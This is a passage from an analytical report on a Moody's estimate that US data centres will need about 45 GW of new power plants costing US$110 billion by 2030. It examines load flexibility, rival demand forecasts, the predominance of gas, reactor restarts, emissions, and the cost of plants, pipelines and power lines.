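A more serious problem for the next few years is that factories, heating and electric cars will compete with data centres for the same idle plants. The IEA expects data centres to account for only about half of the growth in American electricity demand. Howland (2026) reports in *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030* that, according to the consulting firm ICF, PJM and ERCOT have no spare capacity for demand growth beyond 2027. This is compatible with the Duke result, since a grid can be short of power in its worst hours and have plenty in the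 others. But it means that inflexible data centres in those two regions would need new plants almost from the start. Muthiah and Parmar (2026), two ICF specialists, write in *How load flexibility buys time for America’s data center boom* that developers in markets short of supply increasingly have to bring either their own power or flexibility to get a grid connection.

The Duke definition of flexibility also includes switching to on-site generators. A data centre that builds a gas plant and runs it at peak hours relieves the grid, but it has still built a new power plant. The saving is clearer when the data centre's computers do less work or when it uses backup generators it already owns, though air pollution rules often limit how long those generators can run.

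### Whether data centres will cut their draw

Data centres can cut their power use at short notice by having their computers do less work. Training an AI model takes weeks or months, so a two-hour pause rarely matters. Operators can also move work to another region, slow the processors or let the building warm slightly. Norris and colleagues describe field research from 2012 in which data centres shed about 10% of their load within 6 to 15 minutes. Google has since postponed non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska and elsewhere. One cryptocurrency miner in Texas cut its demand by as much as 95% at peak times, and in one month earned more from doing so than from mining.

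AI companies have less reason to follow the miner's example. According to the IEA, electricity is a small part of the cost of a data centre compared with the computers, so leaving expensive chips idle to save on power usually loses more money than it saves. Companies that rent out space often don't know which of their tenants' tasks could wait, and their contracts may penalise interruptions. Answering users' questions is harder to postpone than training, and it accounts for about 60% of a model's yearly energy use, according to EPRI figures that the Duke researchers cite.

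A faster grid connection is a much better incentive. A developer that agrees to the equivalent of 22 hours of shutdown a year and gets connected a year earlier gains up to 8,760 hours of computing. BloombergNEF lists these "non-firm" connections, which let the grid operator limit supply when the grid is strained, among the policies that can speed up grid access.

In 2026 companies have made more progress on agreements than on results from large sites. Two days after Moody's published its estimate, Emerald AI, Google and Nvidia launched an alliance to promote data centres that adjust their power use to grid conditions. *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance to Advance Flexible AI Data* (Parker, 2026) lists methods including moving computing work, discharging batteries and running paired generators. All three companies would profit from faster connections, and *Tech giants launch flexible-power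 coalition for data centers* (Harder, 2026) adds that the industry has had few wins lately. Utilities are interested too, but *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) found in June that the two sides were still looking for common operating guidelines. Until they have them, a utility can't safely leave a plant out of its plans because a data centre has promised to be flexible.

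In 2026, data centres shed 3 GW of demand from the PJM grid within seconds, according to Savalia's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026). Planned cuts help when the grid is short of power, but a sudden, unplanned drop of this size leaves it with 3 GW too much, and operators have to reduce output at once to keep the system stable. Savalia expects rules that require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances.

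Flexibility is therefore more likely to reduce the 45 GW than to eliminate it. If every new data centre could reliably cut its draw by a quarter when power supply is tightest, the dependable capacity they need would fall from about 35 GW to 26 GW. That would avoid a lot of construction but save much less fuel, because existing plants would have to run for more hours.

### Estimates that are far higher than 45 GW

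Other analysts think the country needs much more. Wilden (2026), in *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans*, reports a Bank of America projection that data centre demand will exceed utilities' planned additions by more than 100 GW through 2030. Higher projected demand probably explains part of the difference. With growth counted from the IEA's level for 2025, Moody's 45 GW would become about 68 GW if data centres used 530 TWh in 2030, as BloombergNEF's latest global forecast suggests, and about 95 GW if they used the Berkeley laboratory's figure of 649 TWh.

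Part of the difference may also come from what the gigawatts measure. BloombergNEF's base model puts US data centre demand at about 118 GW in 2030, according to *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (Walton, 2026). That would mean about 510 TWh a year if it is the rated power of installed equipment, using the IEA's capacity factor, or about 830 TWh if it is the highest actual draw, using a load factor of 80%. Gigawatts can also measure the capacity of a grid connection. According to the IEA, EPRI found that the very large sites it examined used on average 75% of their connected capacity, and smaller shared ones 57%.

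The same growth of 202 TWh can produce any of the following figures:

| What the figure counts | GW |
|---|---|
| Average draw of the new data centres | 23 |
| Their peak draw, at a load factor of 80% | 29 |
| Dependable grid plants, with losses and a 15% reserve | 35 |
| Gas turbines, if every new site powered itself | 37 to 49 |
| Installed capacity of the data centres | 48 |
| Solar farms producing the same electricity over a year | 92 |

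A report from ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, differs most from Moody's estimate. It forecasts that the United States could add over 45 GW of computing capacity by 2030, which would take up to 150 GW of new generation. That upper figure is more than three times the 45 GW of new power plants in Moody's estimate.

Most of that factor comes from the choice of plants. ADNOC expects renewables to make up 85% of the country's new capacity, and says they need three to four times the grid capacity of conventional plants because their output varies and is low on average. At that ratio, meeting the same demand with that mix instead of the reconstruction's 35 GW of dependable plants would take 81 to 97 GW, roughly double Moody's figure.

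The rest comes from busier computers. ADNOC equates its 150 GW with the needs of 30 million American households. At about 10,500 kilowatt-hours each, those households use 315 TWh a year. That is an average of 36 GW, which is 80% of the 45 GW of computing capacity and more than 1.5 times the IEA's figure of 23 GW for growth. Raising the range of 81–97 GW in the same proportion gives 126–151 GW.

ADNOC produces and sells natural gas, so it benefits if people think renewables require an enormous building programme. Its arithmetic is consistent, but a gigawatt of solar differs from a gigawatt of gas in price and in how much electricity it generates, so 150 GW of mostly renewable plants would not necessarily cost three times as much as Moody's 45 GW. Moody's total is this low largely because more than two-thirds of it is gas.

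## Why most of the new plants would burn gas

Data centre developers want power at every hour of the day, within two or three years. Gas plants come closest to offering both, which is most likely why they make up more than 30 GW of the 45 GW in the Moody's estimate. Solar farms need a lot of battery storage to run servers through the night, and companies are trying to reopen only three closed nuclear reactors.

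### What each kind of plant offers a data centre

A gas plant can run at any hour unless it breaks down or needs maintenance, and a reactor runs almost constantly between refuelling shutdowns, but solar panels produce no power at night. A data centre that draws a constant 1 GW uses 14 gigawatt-hours during a 14-hour winter night. A typical 1 GW grid battery runs out after about four hours, so the site would need three and a half of them. The panels would have to recharge the batteries the next day while also powering the servers, and the batteries would run out during a cloudy week. Rhodium Group's *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (2026) compares eight ways to power a data centre, and even its cleanest off-grid option, with 95% clean generation, uses gas as a backup.

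Solar also needs far more land. A large solar farm takes up roughly six acres per megawatt, so the 4 GW of panels needed to match a 1 GW data centre's yearly use would cover about 24,000 acres (97 square kilometres). *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) describes two gas-powered sites in west Texas, one for Amazon and one for Microsoft, that together cover 10,000 acres and could generate more than 10 GW. That is about an acre per megawatt, including the data centres. A developer can build a solar farm where there is more room, but must then wait for a grid connection to carry the electricity to the data centre.

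Rabobank, a Dutch bank, puts the wait for grid power at 36 to 84 months, while a data centre takes 12 to 24 months to build. A finished building could therefore stand without grid power for one to six years. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI avoided the wait by trucking mobile gas turbines to its data centre in Memphis, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom*.

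Solar farms are quick to build too, but new power plants of every kind, including gas, have to wait to connect to the grid. Inside Climate News' *Riding the High From Data Centers*, published in 2025, gives the wait as nearly five years for projects finished in 2023, up from less than two years for those finished in 2008. Gas therefore saves the most time when a developer builds the plant at the data center, though a long backlog for the most efficient turbines has reduced that advantage.

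One disadvantage of gas plants is that their owners have to buy fuel for as long as the plants run, at prices that can jump. Sunlight is free, and uranium is a small part of a reactor's cost. Utilities have less reason to worry about fuel prices than other owners, because most states let them pass fuel costs directly on to customers. Rob Gramlich, president of the consultancy Grid Strategies, told Inside Climate News that utilities also earn more from building plants in their own territory than from contracting for renewable power, which independent companies usually produce. Part of the preference for gas therefore comes from how states regulate utilities, and would exist even if solar power were available at night.

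### The three reactor restarts

| Reactor | State | Closed | Capacity | Planned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades | Michigan | 2022 | 805 megawatts | Final tests under way |
| Crane (formerly Three Mile Island 1) | Pennsylvania | 2019 | 835 megawatts | 2027 |
| Duane Arnold | Iowa | 2020 | 615 megawatts | Early 2029 |

These reactors total 2,255 MW, or 5.01% of 45 GW. Moody's figure of "less than 5 per cent" is consistent with this if its unrounded total was slightly above 45 GW, or if it expected one reactor not to be ready by 2030. Without Duane Arnold, which has the latest target date, the share would be 3.6%.

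Palisades is the closest to running. Workers have loaded all 204 fuel assemblies and fastened the head of the reactor vessel, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (30 November 2026). They still have to test the control and safety systems, bring the coolant up to its normal temperature and pressure, start the chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid. No American reactor has yet restarted after closing for decommissioning. Palisades' owner, Holtec, halted loading in September after a fuel assembly tilted over, and retrieved it with a machine that engineers designed and built in two weeks.

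Constellation, which owns Crane, says the restart is ahead of schedule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished its environmental review in September, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026), and Constellation has asked it for an exemption and three licence amendments. The federal government has lent US$1 billion towards the Crane restart. It has also agreed to lend up to US$1.9 billion for Duane Arnold, according to World Nuclear News' *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC shares Duane Arnold restart progress at public hearing* (2026) gives early 2029 as the target for that reactor. A two-year delay would push it past the end of the Moody's forecast.

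Other nuclear power could add a little. *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (Walton, 2026) reports that Constellation signed 20-year contracts with Google and Amazon that support almost 1.1 GW of nuclear expansions. It signed them about three weeks after Moody's published its estimate. Technology companies also plan to finance more than 20 GW of small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories. But in *Energy supply for AI*, part of its 2025 report, the IEA doesn't expect the first American ones until after 2030.

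### Checking the gas figure

Engineers know how much heat a gas plant needs to generate each kilowatt-hour, so the 4 billion cubic feet of extra gas a day in the Moody's estimate can be used to calculate how much electricity the agency expected the gas plants to produce. A cubic foot of gas contains about 1,037 British thermal units (Btu) of heat, so 4 billion cubic feet a day comes to about 1.5 quadrillion Btu a year.

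How much electricity a gas plant gets from its fuel depends on its turbines. A simple-cycle plant, also called single-cycle, burns gas to spin a turbine and releases the exhaust while it is still hot enough to boil water. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to make steam, which drives a second turbine. A combined-cycle plant needs about 7,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, so it converts 49% of the heat into electricity. A reasonably good simple-cycle turbine needs about 9,000 Btu and converts 38%.

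This reconstruction applies those rates to the reported volume of gas and to plant capacity rounded to 30 GW. The middle row assumes that 13.5 GW of on-site plants use simple-cycle turbines and the other 16.5 GW are combined-cycle plants.

| Type of plant | Btu per kilowatt-hour | Electricity a year | Capacity factor of the 30 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combined-cycle | 7,000 | 216 TWh | 82% |
| Both types | 7,900 | 192 TWh | 73% |
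| All simple-cycle | 9,000 | 168 TWh | 64% |

Day and Chediak based their emissions calculation on the fuel consumption of a typical single-cycle generator, and their totals imply almost exactly the 9,000 Btu rate. They also give 60% as the industry's average capacity factor. Running 30 GW at 82% would be high by that standard, although data centres need power more steadily than most customers. The middle row is the most believable of the three, since developers mostly choose simpler machines for their own sites and utilities prefer efficient ones.

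In the first row, gas alone would more than cover the 202 TWh by which the IEA expects data centre use to grow from 2025. It would cover 89% of the growth from 2024. The reactors and 8 GW of solar would add about 35 TWh. In all three rows, gas makes up two-thirds of the new capacity but about five-sixths of the new electricity, so the capacity figures in the Moody's estimate understate how much of the new electricity would come from gas.

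### Why the IEA sees more renewable power

The 2025 IEA analysis projects a much more even split, with gas supplying over 130 TWh more to US data centres in 2030 than in 2024, and renewables 110 TWh more. Producing 110 TWh from solar alone would take about 50 GW of panels, more than all the plants in the Moody's estimate combined.

Both sets of figures could be right, because Moody's counts new plants, while the IEA counts the electricity that data centres physically consume, including grid power. The IEA assigns each site the fuel mix of its local grid, so if a state's grid goes from 20% to 30% solar and wind, a ten-year-old data centre there counts as 30% solar and wind too. Some of the IEA's 110 TWh therefore supplies data centres that already exist, and much of it would come from solar and wind farms that companies are building for the whole country.

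They can also both be right because nobody can trace electricity through a grid from one plant to one customer. If a utility adds a gas plant and several solar farms in the same year that a data centre opens, an analyst has to decide which to count as the data centre's. Moody's may have counted the gas plant because servers run all night.

### The case for a cleaner mix

The US as a whole is building far more solar than gas. Howland reported that ICF forecasts 445 GW of new capacity by 2030, mainly solar and storage. The plants in the Moody's estimate would be only a tenth of that. BloombergNEF's *US Clean Power Rises With Data Centers* (2026) forecasts record additions of clean power, partly because of data centres. Given these figures, it seems odd that data centres would need a mix that is two-thirds gas.

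The best evidence on the other side is how utilities changed their plans when their demand forecasts rose. RMI, a non-profit organisation that promotes clean energy, reviewed the long-term plans of 128 American utilities. Those that had updated their plans since the end of 2023 added 52 GW of gas and only 4 GW of wind and solar, mainly because of data centres, according to Inside Climate News. The same plans still contained 258 GW of wind and solar through 2035, compared with 102 GW of gas. Utilities were going to build most of the solar anyway, and they added gas because of data centres. A forecast of the plants that companies will build because of data centres should therefore include a lot of gas, even though the national total is mostly solar.

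Environmental groups reply that utilities could have chosen differently. Solar, wind and batteries made up 95% of the projects waiting to join the grid at the end of 2023. Jeremy Fisher of the Sierra Club argued that these could meet the vast majority of many data centres' needs, given the political will. The projects exist, but the queue is slow, and developers have historically completed only about one in five. His argument is mainly a case for connecting projects faster, which could change what companies build in the 2030s more than what they finish by 2030.

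In 2025 Gramlich expected cancelled permits and the loss of federal tax credits to slow renewable growth within a few years. In November 2026 BloombergNEF was still forecasting records, partly because of tax credits, so growth could weaken as developers lose access to them.

A more practical proposal is to build the gas plants but burn less gas in them. Adding 20 GW of solar to the plants in the Moody's estimate would produce about 44 TWh a year and save almost a quarter of the gas. Developers would have to pay for both, because the servers would still need nearly as many gas plants after dark. Hausfather (2026), in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions*, recommends supplementing gas with solar and storage at sites that stay off the grid, and Amazon is exploring both for its west Texas site. The 20 GW of solar would need about 120,000 acres, which is easier to find in Texas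 than in northern Virginia.

Moody's estimate of the gas share is therefore believable for plants completed by 2030, especially those on site. A cleaner mix is more likely to reduce the hours that gas plants run than to remove the need to build them.

### How much on-site gas developers are planning

Developers have announced on-site plants with many times the roughly 13.5 GW of capacity in the Moody's estimate. Cleanview, a firm that tracks American power and data centre projects, counted 56 GW at 46 data centres in *Bypassing the Grid*, and its count had reached 97 GW at around 60 by August 2026. BloombergNEF's count is higher and has also risen quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) and EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026).

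| Figure from | Date | Capacity | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | September 2026 | about 13.5 GW | US on-site plants through 2030 |
| IEA | April 2026 | 15 to 27 GW | On-site gas likely to power data centres worldwide by 2030, mostly in the US |
| Cleanview | August 2026 | 97 GW | US plans into the early 2030s |
| BloombergNEF | March 2026 | 114 GW | Plans worldwide, with almost 90% of projects in the US |
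| BloombergNEF | August 2026 | 126 GW | US plans |
| BloombergNEF | November 2026 | 165 GW | US plans |

Only the first two rows are forecasts, and they are close to each other. If the United States accounts for about nine-tenths of the IEA's total, as it does of BloombergNEF's, the US range is roughly 14 to 25 GW. Moody's figure is just below that range.

The other rows list announcements. Reliable on-site supply requires 30% to 70% extra capacity, so 165 GW of gas plants could serve roughly 97 to 127 GW of demand. That is at least twice the 48 GW of data centres that the IEA expects the country to add by 2030. If the IEA is right about demand, many of the plans must be for later years or for data centres that will never be built. About 2 GW was running in August 2026, most of it at xAI.

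The announcements are more useful as evidence of the kind of equipment that developers want. Hausfather, a climate scientist, used Cleanview's data to estimate the mix for off-grid data centres. Simple-cycle turbines account for about 46% of planned capacity, piston engines for 34%, fuel cells, which convert gas to electricity chemically, for 14%, and combined-cycle plants for effectively none. He warns that only about 30% of the planned capacity has identified equipment, so these shares are rough, but they support treating Moody's on-site plants as the less efficient kind. Some developers have bought trailer-mounted generators, refurbished industrial turbines and turbines designed for aircraft and warships, according to Hürriyet Daily News. People living nearby breathe the nitrogen oxides and fine particles that this equipment emits, and the civil rights group NAACP is suing xAI over turbines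 in Mississippi that power the company's Memphis data centre.

### What the gas would emit

Burning gas releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million Btu, so the extra gas in the Moody's estimate would release about 80 million tonnes a year. Because Moody's gives the amount of gas, less efficient turbines would produce less electricity but the same emissions. The US power industry emitted about 1,485 million tonnes in 2025, according to the federal figures that Day and Chediak cite, so the extra gas would add a little over 5%.

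That leaves out gas that leaks on its way to the plant, which Hausfather assumes is 2.3% of production. Gas is mostly methane, which traps far more heat than carbon dioxide. If a tonne of methane counts as 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide, these leaks would add the equivalent of about 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Piston engines would add more, because some gas passes through them unburned.

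BloombergNEF's figures are much larger because they cover every announced on-site plant. In its November report, commissioned by Bloomberg Philanthropies, BloombergNEF estimates that these plants would emit 345 million tonnes a year if developers built them all. The IEA projects around 350 million tonnes in 2035 for all the world's data centres. BloombergNEF's estimate is a poor guide to actual emissions because it is based on announcements.

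BloombergNEF also says the plants would raise emissions by the equivalent of 10% of the US power sector's 2025 total, although 345 million tonnes is 23% of that total. The 10% figure probably counts only the extra emissions from using on-site gas instead of grid electricity. Hausfather found that on-site engines and simple-cycle turbines emit 63% to 80% more per unit of electricity than average grid power, including methane. The same amount of grid power would cause roughly 190 to 210 million tonnes of emissions, and the difference is 9% to 10% of the power sector's total.

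In six of the seven data centre regions that Hausfather examined, engines and simple-cycle turbines emit 36% to 95% more than the local grid. The exception is Cheyenne, Wyoming, where coal still generates nearly 60% of the electricity and on-site gas is about as dirty as the grid. A combined-cycle plant or a fuel cell on site would emit much less, at 7% to 10% above the US average. Most of the extra pollution therefore comes from using engines and simple-cycle turbines, which developers can get quickly, and comparatively little comes from the decision to burn gas on site.

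How long those machines run matters even more. BloombergNEF expects most data centres to get a grid connection eventually but sees a risk that owners will keep running plants meant to be temporary, according to Latitude Media, an energy news site. The 13.5 GW of on-site plants in the Moody's estimate would emit about 41 million tonnes a year if they were all simple-cycle and ran as much as the other gas plants. If they ran for seven years before the data centres switched to the grid, as in one of Rhodium Group's options, they would emit about 290 million tonnes in total, compared with 1.2 billion over 30 years.

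Inefficient turbines are expensive to run around the clock, so owners with a grid connection have a reason to use them less. Many will probably keep the turbines as backup or for the hours when grid power is expensive, which would put lifetime emissions well below the 30-year figure. A gas plant on the grid can cut its output whenever solar and wind power are plentiful, but a plant that never gets a connection has to keep burning gas unless its owner adds solar panels or batteries.

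## What the plants cost, and what the US$110 billion leaves out

The Moody's estimate works out at about US$2,440 per kilowatt of capacity. That is more than twice the price of a large gas plant in the US government's tables, but close to the quotes developers were getting for new plants in 2026, so Moody's doesn't seem to have underpriced them. But the estimate appears to cover only the plants, and the power lines and gas pipelines that go with them would cost tens of billions of dollars more.

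### What a kilowatt costs in 2026

The lowest prices come from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, which is separate from the IEA in Paris. EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) gives US$1,032 to US$1,086 per kilowatt for a combined-cycle gas plant. Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), the financial advisory firm's yearly comparison of power costs, gives US$1,450 to US$2,100.

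Utilities' applications to state regulators show the cost of individual plants. In November 2026 West Virginia's regulator approved a 1,200 MW combined-cycle plant for US$2.48 billion, or about US$2,070 per kilowatt, as Marcellus Drilling News (2026) reported in *WV PSC Approves $2.48B, 1,200-MW Gas-Fired Plant in Mon County*. Two months earlier North Carolina's regulator refused to let Duke Energy build a 255 MW simple-cycle turbine for US$584 million, or about US$2,290 per kilowatt, according to *Duke's $584M NC Gas Peaker Denied Over Data Center Cost Worries* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026).

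| US$ per kilowatt | EIA, April 2026 | Lazard, July 2026 | Recent filings and quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas | 1,032 to 1,086 | 1,450 to 2,100 | 2,070 (West Virginia); 2,400 to 2,600 (quotes cited by Lazard) |
| Simple-cycle gas | 1,158 (large industrial turbine); 2,275 (turbine derived from a jet engine) | 1,100 to 1,650 | 2,290 (North Carolina) |
| Solar | 1,484 | 1,250 to 1,850 | 2,600 (West Virginia) |
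| Four-hour battery | 1,521 | 1,080 to 1,460 | none |

The EIA's combined-cycle price is too low to use for plants that open in 2029 or 2030. It applies to a plant that comes online in 2026, whose owner probably ordered the turbines before most of the recent price rises. It also leaves out interest during construction, but that explains little of the gap. At 8% a year over a three-year project, interest would add about 12%, raising the price from US$1,086 to roughly US$1,220.

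Lazard's main range lags behind the market too. The quotes of US$2,400 to US$2,600 per kilowatt are for early-stage projects that would open after 2028, and Lazard expects its estimates to rise as developers build those plants. The Moody's average of US$2,440 falls within the range of those quotes, although it also covers solar and batteries, which cost less per kilowatt.

Duke's simple-cycle turbine would have cost more per kilowatt than West Virginia's combined-cycle plant, although simple-cycle plants have no steam equipment and should cost less. Duke wouldn't have needed a new site either. Wagner (2026) reports in *In rare step, NC Utilities Commission denies Duke Energy permission to build* that the turbine would have been the sixth of its kind at an existing power station. DiGangi (2026) reports in *North Carolina regulators deny Duke Energy gas turbine request over ‘staggering’ cost*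 that the regulators found the cost "staggering".

The West Virginia solar price is less useful because small sites usually cost more per kilowatt. It covers 70 MW across three sites, while Lazard's solar farms have 100 to 200 MW each. More filings would make the averages more reliable, but GridLab's *The New Reality of Power Generation* (2025) points out that the most detailed filings are often confidential.

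### Why gas plants became so expensive

Lazard calculates what a new plant must earn for each megawatt-hour over its lifetime to cover its costs and pay its investors. For a combined-cycle plant, the average was US$60 in 2021, US$70 in 2023 and US$90 in 2026. Lazard uses a standard gas price to make the years comparable, so most of the increase probably comes from construction costs.

BloombergNEF found that the average combined-cycle gas project cost less than US$1,500 per kilowatt to build in 2023 and US$2,157 in 2025 (Saul, 2026, *Cost to Build a Natural Gas-Fired Power Plant Surges 66%, BNEF Says*). The time needed to bring a gas plant online grew by 23% over the same two years (Marshall, 2026, *Cost of building US gas plants spikes 66%, report says*). Delays add to the cost because the owner pays interest and keeps crews on site for longer before the plant earns revenue.

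Turbines are the main reason. The EIA revised its 2026 cost estimates for gas plants using a study for the grid operator PJM, which found that the materials and labour needed for turbines were in short supply. The revision raised the estimated cost of a simple-cycle plant by about 40% and that of a combined-cycle plant by 20%. The larger increase for simple-cycle plants fits a turbine shortage, since they consist of little besides the turbine.

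Data centres also help push up the cost of the plants built to supply them. BloombergNEF attributes the continued high demand for turbines to data centre development. A technology company that orders turbines for its own site joins the same queue as utilities, and manufacturers can charge both more.

Switching to other kinds of plant wouldn't have avoided the inflation. Between Lazard's 2025 and 2026 editions, the average lifetime cost of electricity rose 15% for combined-cycle gas, 18% for large solar farms and about 36% for four-hour batteries. Lazard blames the battery increase largely on tariffs, which cut developers off from cheap Chinese cells.

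Forecasters disagree about how long gas plants will stay expensive. The consultancy E3 expects construction costs to ease significantly in the 2030s, while BloombergNEF expects them to stay high for the foreseeable future. Under either forecast, a developer who wants a plant running by 2030 can expect little relief from high prices, because the equipment has to be bought well before then.

### Rebuilding the total from its parts

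The Moody's total can be rebuilt by applying these prices to the mix of plants reconstructed earlier, with combined-cycle gas plants on the grid and simple-cycle ones at the data centres. Moody's may have used a different mix and different prices.

| Part of the mix | EIA prices | Middle of Lazard's ranges | Latest prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas, 16.5 GW | US$17.9 billion | US$29.3 billion | US$41.3 billion |
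| Simple-cycle gas, 13.5 GW | US$15.6 billion | US$18.6 billion | US$30.9 billion |
| Solar, 8 GW | US$11.9 billion | US$12.4 billion | US$14.8 billion |
| Batteries, 4.75 GW | US$7.2 billion | US$6.0 billion | US$6.9 billion |
| Reactor restarts, 2.25 GW | US$6.8 billion | US$6.8 billion | US$6.8 billion |
| **Total, 45 GW** | **US$59 billion** | **US$73 billion** | **US$101 billion** |

The EIA column uses the agency's costs for the more expensive of its two combined-cycle plants and for the large industrial turbine. The last column uses US$2,500 per kilowatt for combined-cycle plants (the middle of the recent quotes), the price of Duke's turbine for simple-cycle plants, and the top of Lazard's ranges for solar and batteries. All three columns assume US$3,000 per kilowatt for reactor restarts, because the federal loan for the 615 MW Duane Arnold reactor is worth up to about US$3,100 per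 kilowatt. An error of US$1,000 per kilowatt in that assumption would change the total by only US$2.25 billion.

The rebuilt total is below US$110 billion in every column. If the other parts cost what they do in the last column, reaching the Moody's total would require the gas plants to average about US$2,700 per kilowatt, slightly more than the highest quote Lazard cites.

Several ordinary costs could account for the remaining gap of US$9 billion. If the latest prices leave out interest during construction, adding three years of it at 7% would bring the total to about US$111 billion. Some on-site equipment also costs far more than a turbine. The EIA puts fuel cells at US$8,287 per kilowatt, and Hausfather estimates that they make up about 14% of the capacity planned for off-grid data centres. Replacing 14% of the on-site turbines with fuel cells at that price would add US$11 billion.

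The price used for the 13.5 GW of on-site plants comes from a single Duke turbine, but it is almost the same as the EIA's price for jet-derived turbines, which developers in a hurry often buy. The US$110 billion is therefore a reasonable price for 45 GW of plants, perhaps a little high. A reader who checked it only against the EIA's table would wrongly conclude that Moody's had nearly doubled the cost.

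### How the total changes with demand and price

The next table scales the estimate to other forecasts of demand growth from 2025 to 2030. This assumes that every 202 TWh of growth needs 45 GW of plants, as in the Moody's estimate, and that the mix of plants stays the same. Every row starts from the IEA's figure for 2025 except the 451 Research row, which uses that firm's own.

| Growth in data centres' yearly electricity use | Plants needed | At US$1,600 per kW | At US$2,440 per kW | At US$3,000 per kW |
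|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 TWh (IEA forecast for 2030, less 8% for better efficiency) | 37 GW | US$59 billion | US$90 billion | US$111 billion |
| 202 TWh (IEA forecast) | 45 GW | US$72 billion | US$110 billion | US$135 billion |
| 306 TWh (estimate from BloombergNEF's world forecast) | 68 GW | US$109 billion | US$166 billion | US$204 billion |
| 362 TWh (451 Research) | 81 GW | US$130 billion | US$198 billion | US$243 billion |
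| 425 TWh (Berkeley laboratory) | 95 GW | US$152 billion | US$232 billion | US$285 billion |

The lowest price in the table is roughly the average based on the midpoints of Lazard's ranges, and the highest allows for a further rise of just under a quarter. Demand affects the total more than price does. Going from the lowest demand to the highest multiplies the cost by about 2.6, while going from the lowest price to the highest multiplies it by about 1.9. If data centres use 530 TWh in 2030, which fits the evidence better than the IEA's 426 TWh, the plants would cost US$166 billion at the Moody's average price.

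Demand and price also tend to rise together, because developers compete for scarce turbines. The bottom right of the table is therefore more plausible than the bottom left, where developers order twice as many plants as Moody's expects and pay a third less for each.

Wilden reported a Bank of America projection that showed a gap of more than 100 GW. Filling that gap would cost US$244 billion or more, but a very high total may just mean that companies can't build that much capacity by 2030.

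Changing the mix of plants could matter as much as changing the forecast. At the middle of Lazard's range, the 92 GW of solar farms needed to produce 202 TWh a year would cost about US$143 billion. Batteries that could supply an average demand of 23 GW through a 14-hour night would add US$87 billion to US$118 billion. The total of US$230 billion to US$260 billion is more than twice the Moody's figure, and it doesn't include backup for cloudy weeks. The solar farms would, however, need no fuel.

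ADNOC's 150 GW, 85% of it renewable, would cost about US$254 billion if the renewables were all solar farms at Lazard's middle price and the rest were gas plants at US$2,500 per kilowatt. That is 2.3 times Moody's US$110 billion for 3.3 times the capacity.

### The lines and pipelines outside the estimate

The Straits Times describes the US$110 billion as the cost of "new power plants alone", so the figure appears to exclude the equipment that brings gas to the plants and carries electricity away. Some of that equipment would also serve other customers, so it is hard to say how much of its cost is attributable to data centres.

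A gas plant needs a pipe connecting it to a main pipeline, and the extra flow may require new compressor stations. It also usually needs a firm contract for pipeline space, so that the operator doesn't cut it off first during a winter storm. Gas Outlook (2026) reports that owners often bundle these costs into the price of fuel, which keeps them out of the plant's headline price. Craighill (2026), who works for GridLab, a research organisation in California, argues in *Why the true cost of new gas plants is much higher* that regulators overlook pipeline, fuel and storage costs, which she writes can add about 30% to a project's total. For the US$72 billion of gas plants in the last column of the rebuilt total, 30% would be about US$22 billion, though part of that is fuel and not construction.

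The Information reports that AI demand is helping to finance US$50 billion of planned pipelines nationwide. The gas producer EQT quickly sold the available space on its Mountain Valley Pipeline, which runs through Appalachia, to utilities including Duke and Southern. Both said data centres account for nearly all the new demand they expect. EQT has since won federal approval to extend the line into North Carolina.

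Power lines are harder to price. Texas is building a network of extra-high-voltage lines that could cost up to US$33 billion, and its grid operator approved a US$9.4 billion phase in December 2025. An executive at the operator said the lines would be worth building even if fewer data centres arrive, because oil and gas producers and other industries are also switching to electricity. The Information also reports that AI demand is helping to finance tens of billions of dollars of private transmission projects elsewhere.

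Adding the pipelines and the Texas lines to the Moody's figure would give US$193 billion, not counting any private lines. This total overstates the data centres' share, since other customers will use the same pipelines and power lines, but it omits the cost of local grids almost everywhere.

Local grids consist of the substations, transformers and shorter lines that connect individual customers. Their cost is hard to separate from the rest of utilities' budgets. American utilities plan to spend more than US$1.1 trillion over five years, up from US$765 billion in the five years to the end of 2024, according to figures from their trade group, the Edison Electric Institute, in Insurance Journal's *AI-Power Boom to Drive $1.1 Trillion in US Utility Grid Spending* (2025). Utility Dive gives a total of US$1.4 trillion from 2025 to 2030, but an extra year would account for most of the difference.

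The US$1.1 trillion that utilities plan to spend covers power plants as well as wires, so adding US$110 billion to it would count some plants twice. If on-site plants account for 30% of Moody's US$110 billion, the other 70% is US$77 billion. Even if utilities built all of those remaining plants, the plants would make up only 7% of the US$1.1 trillion.

Data centres can't be responsible for all of the remaining roughly US$1 trillion, since utilities were already spending US$765 billion when demand was barely growing. The increase of at least US$335 billion is a better guide to their share, although it also reflects inflation and the switch to electricity elsewhere in the economy. That increase is three times the Moody's figure, so if even a modest share of it went to new substations and lines for data centres, it would add a lot to the cost of powering them.

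The rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned, in research described by Utility Dive, that AI data centres are pushing up the price of metals also used in the grid's transformers, switchgear and power lines. Utilities that budget from past prices may therefore underestimate the cost of their plans.

On-site plants avoid some of this expense, at least until the data centre joins the grid. But they need their own gas connections and spare turbines.

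### Why technology companies will pay for speed

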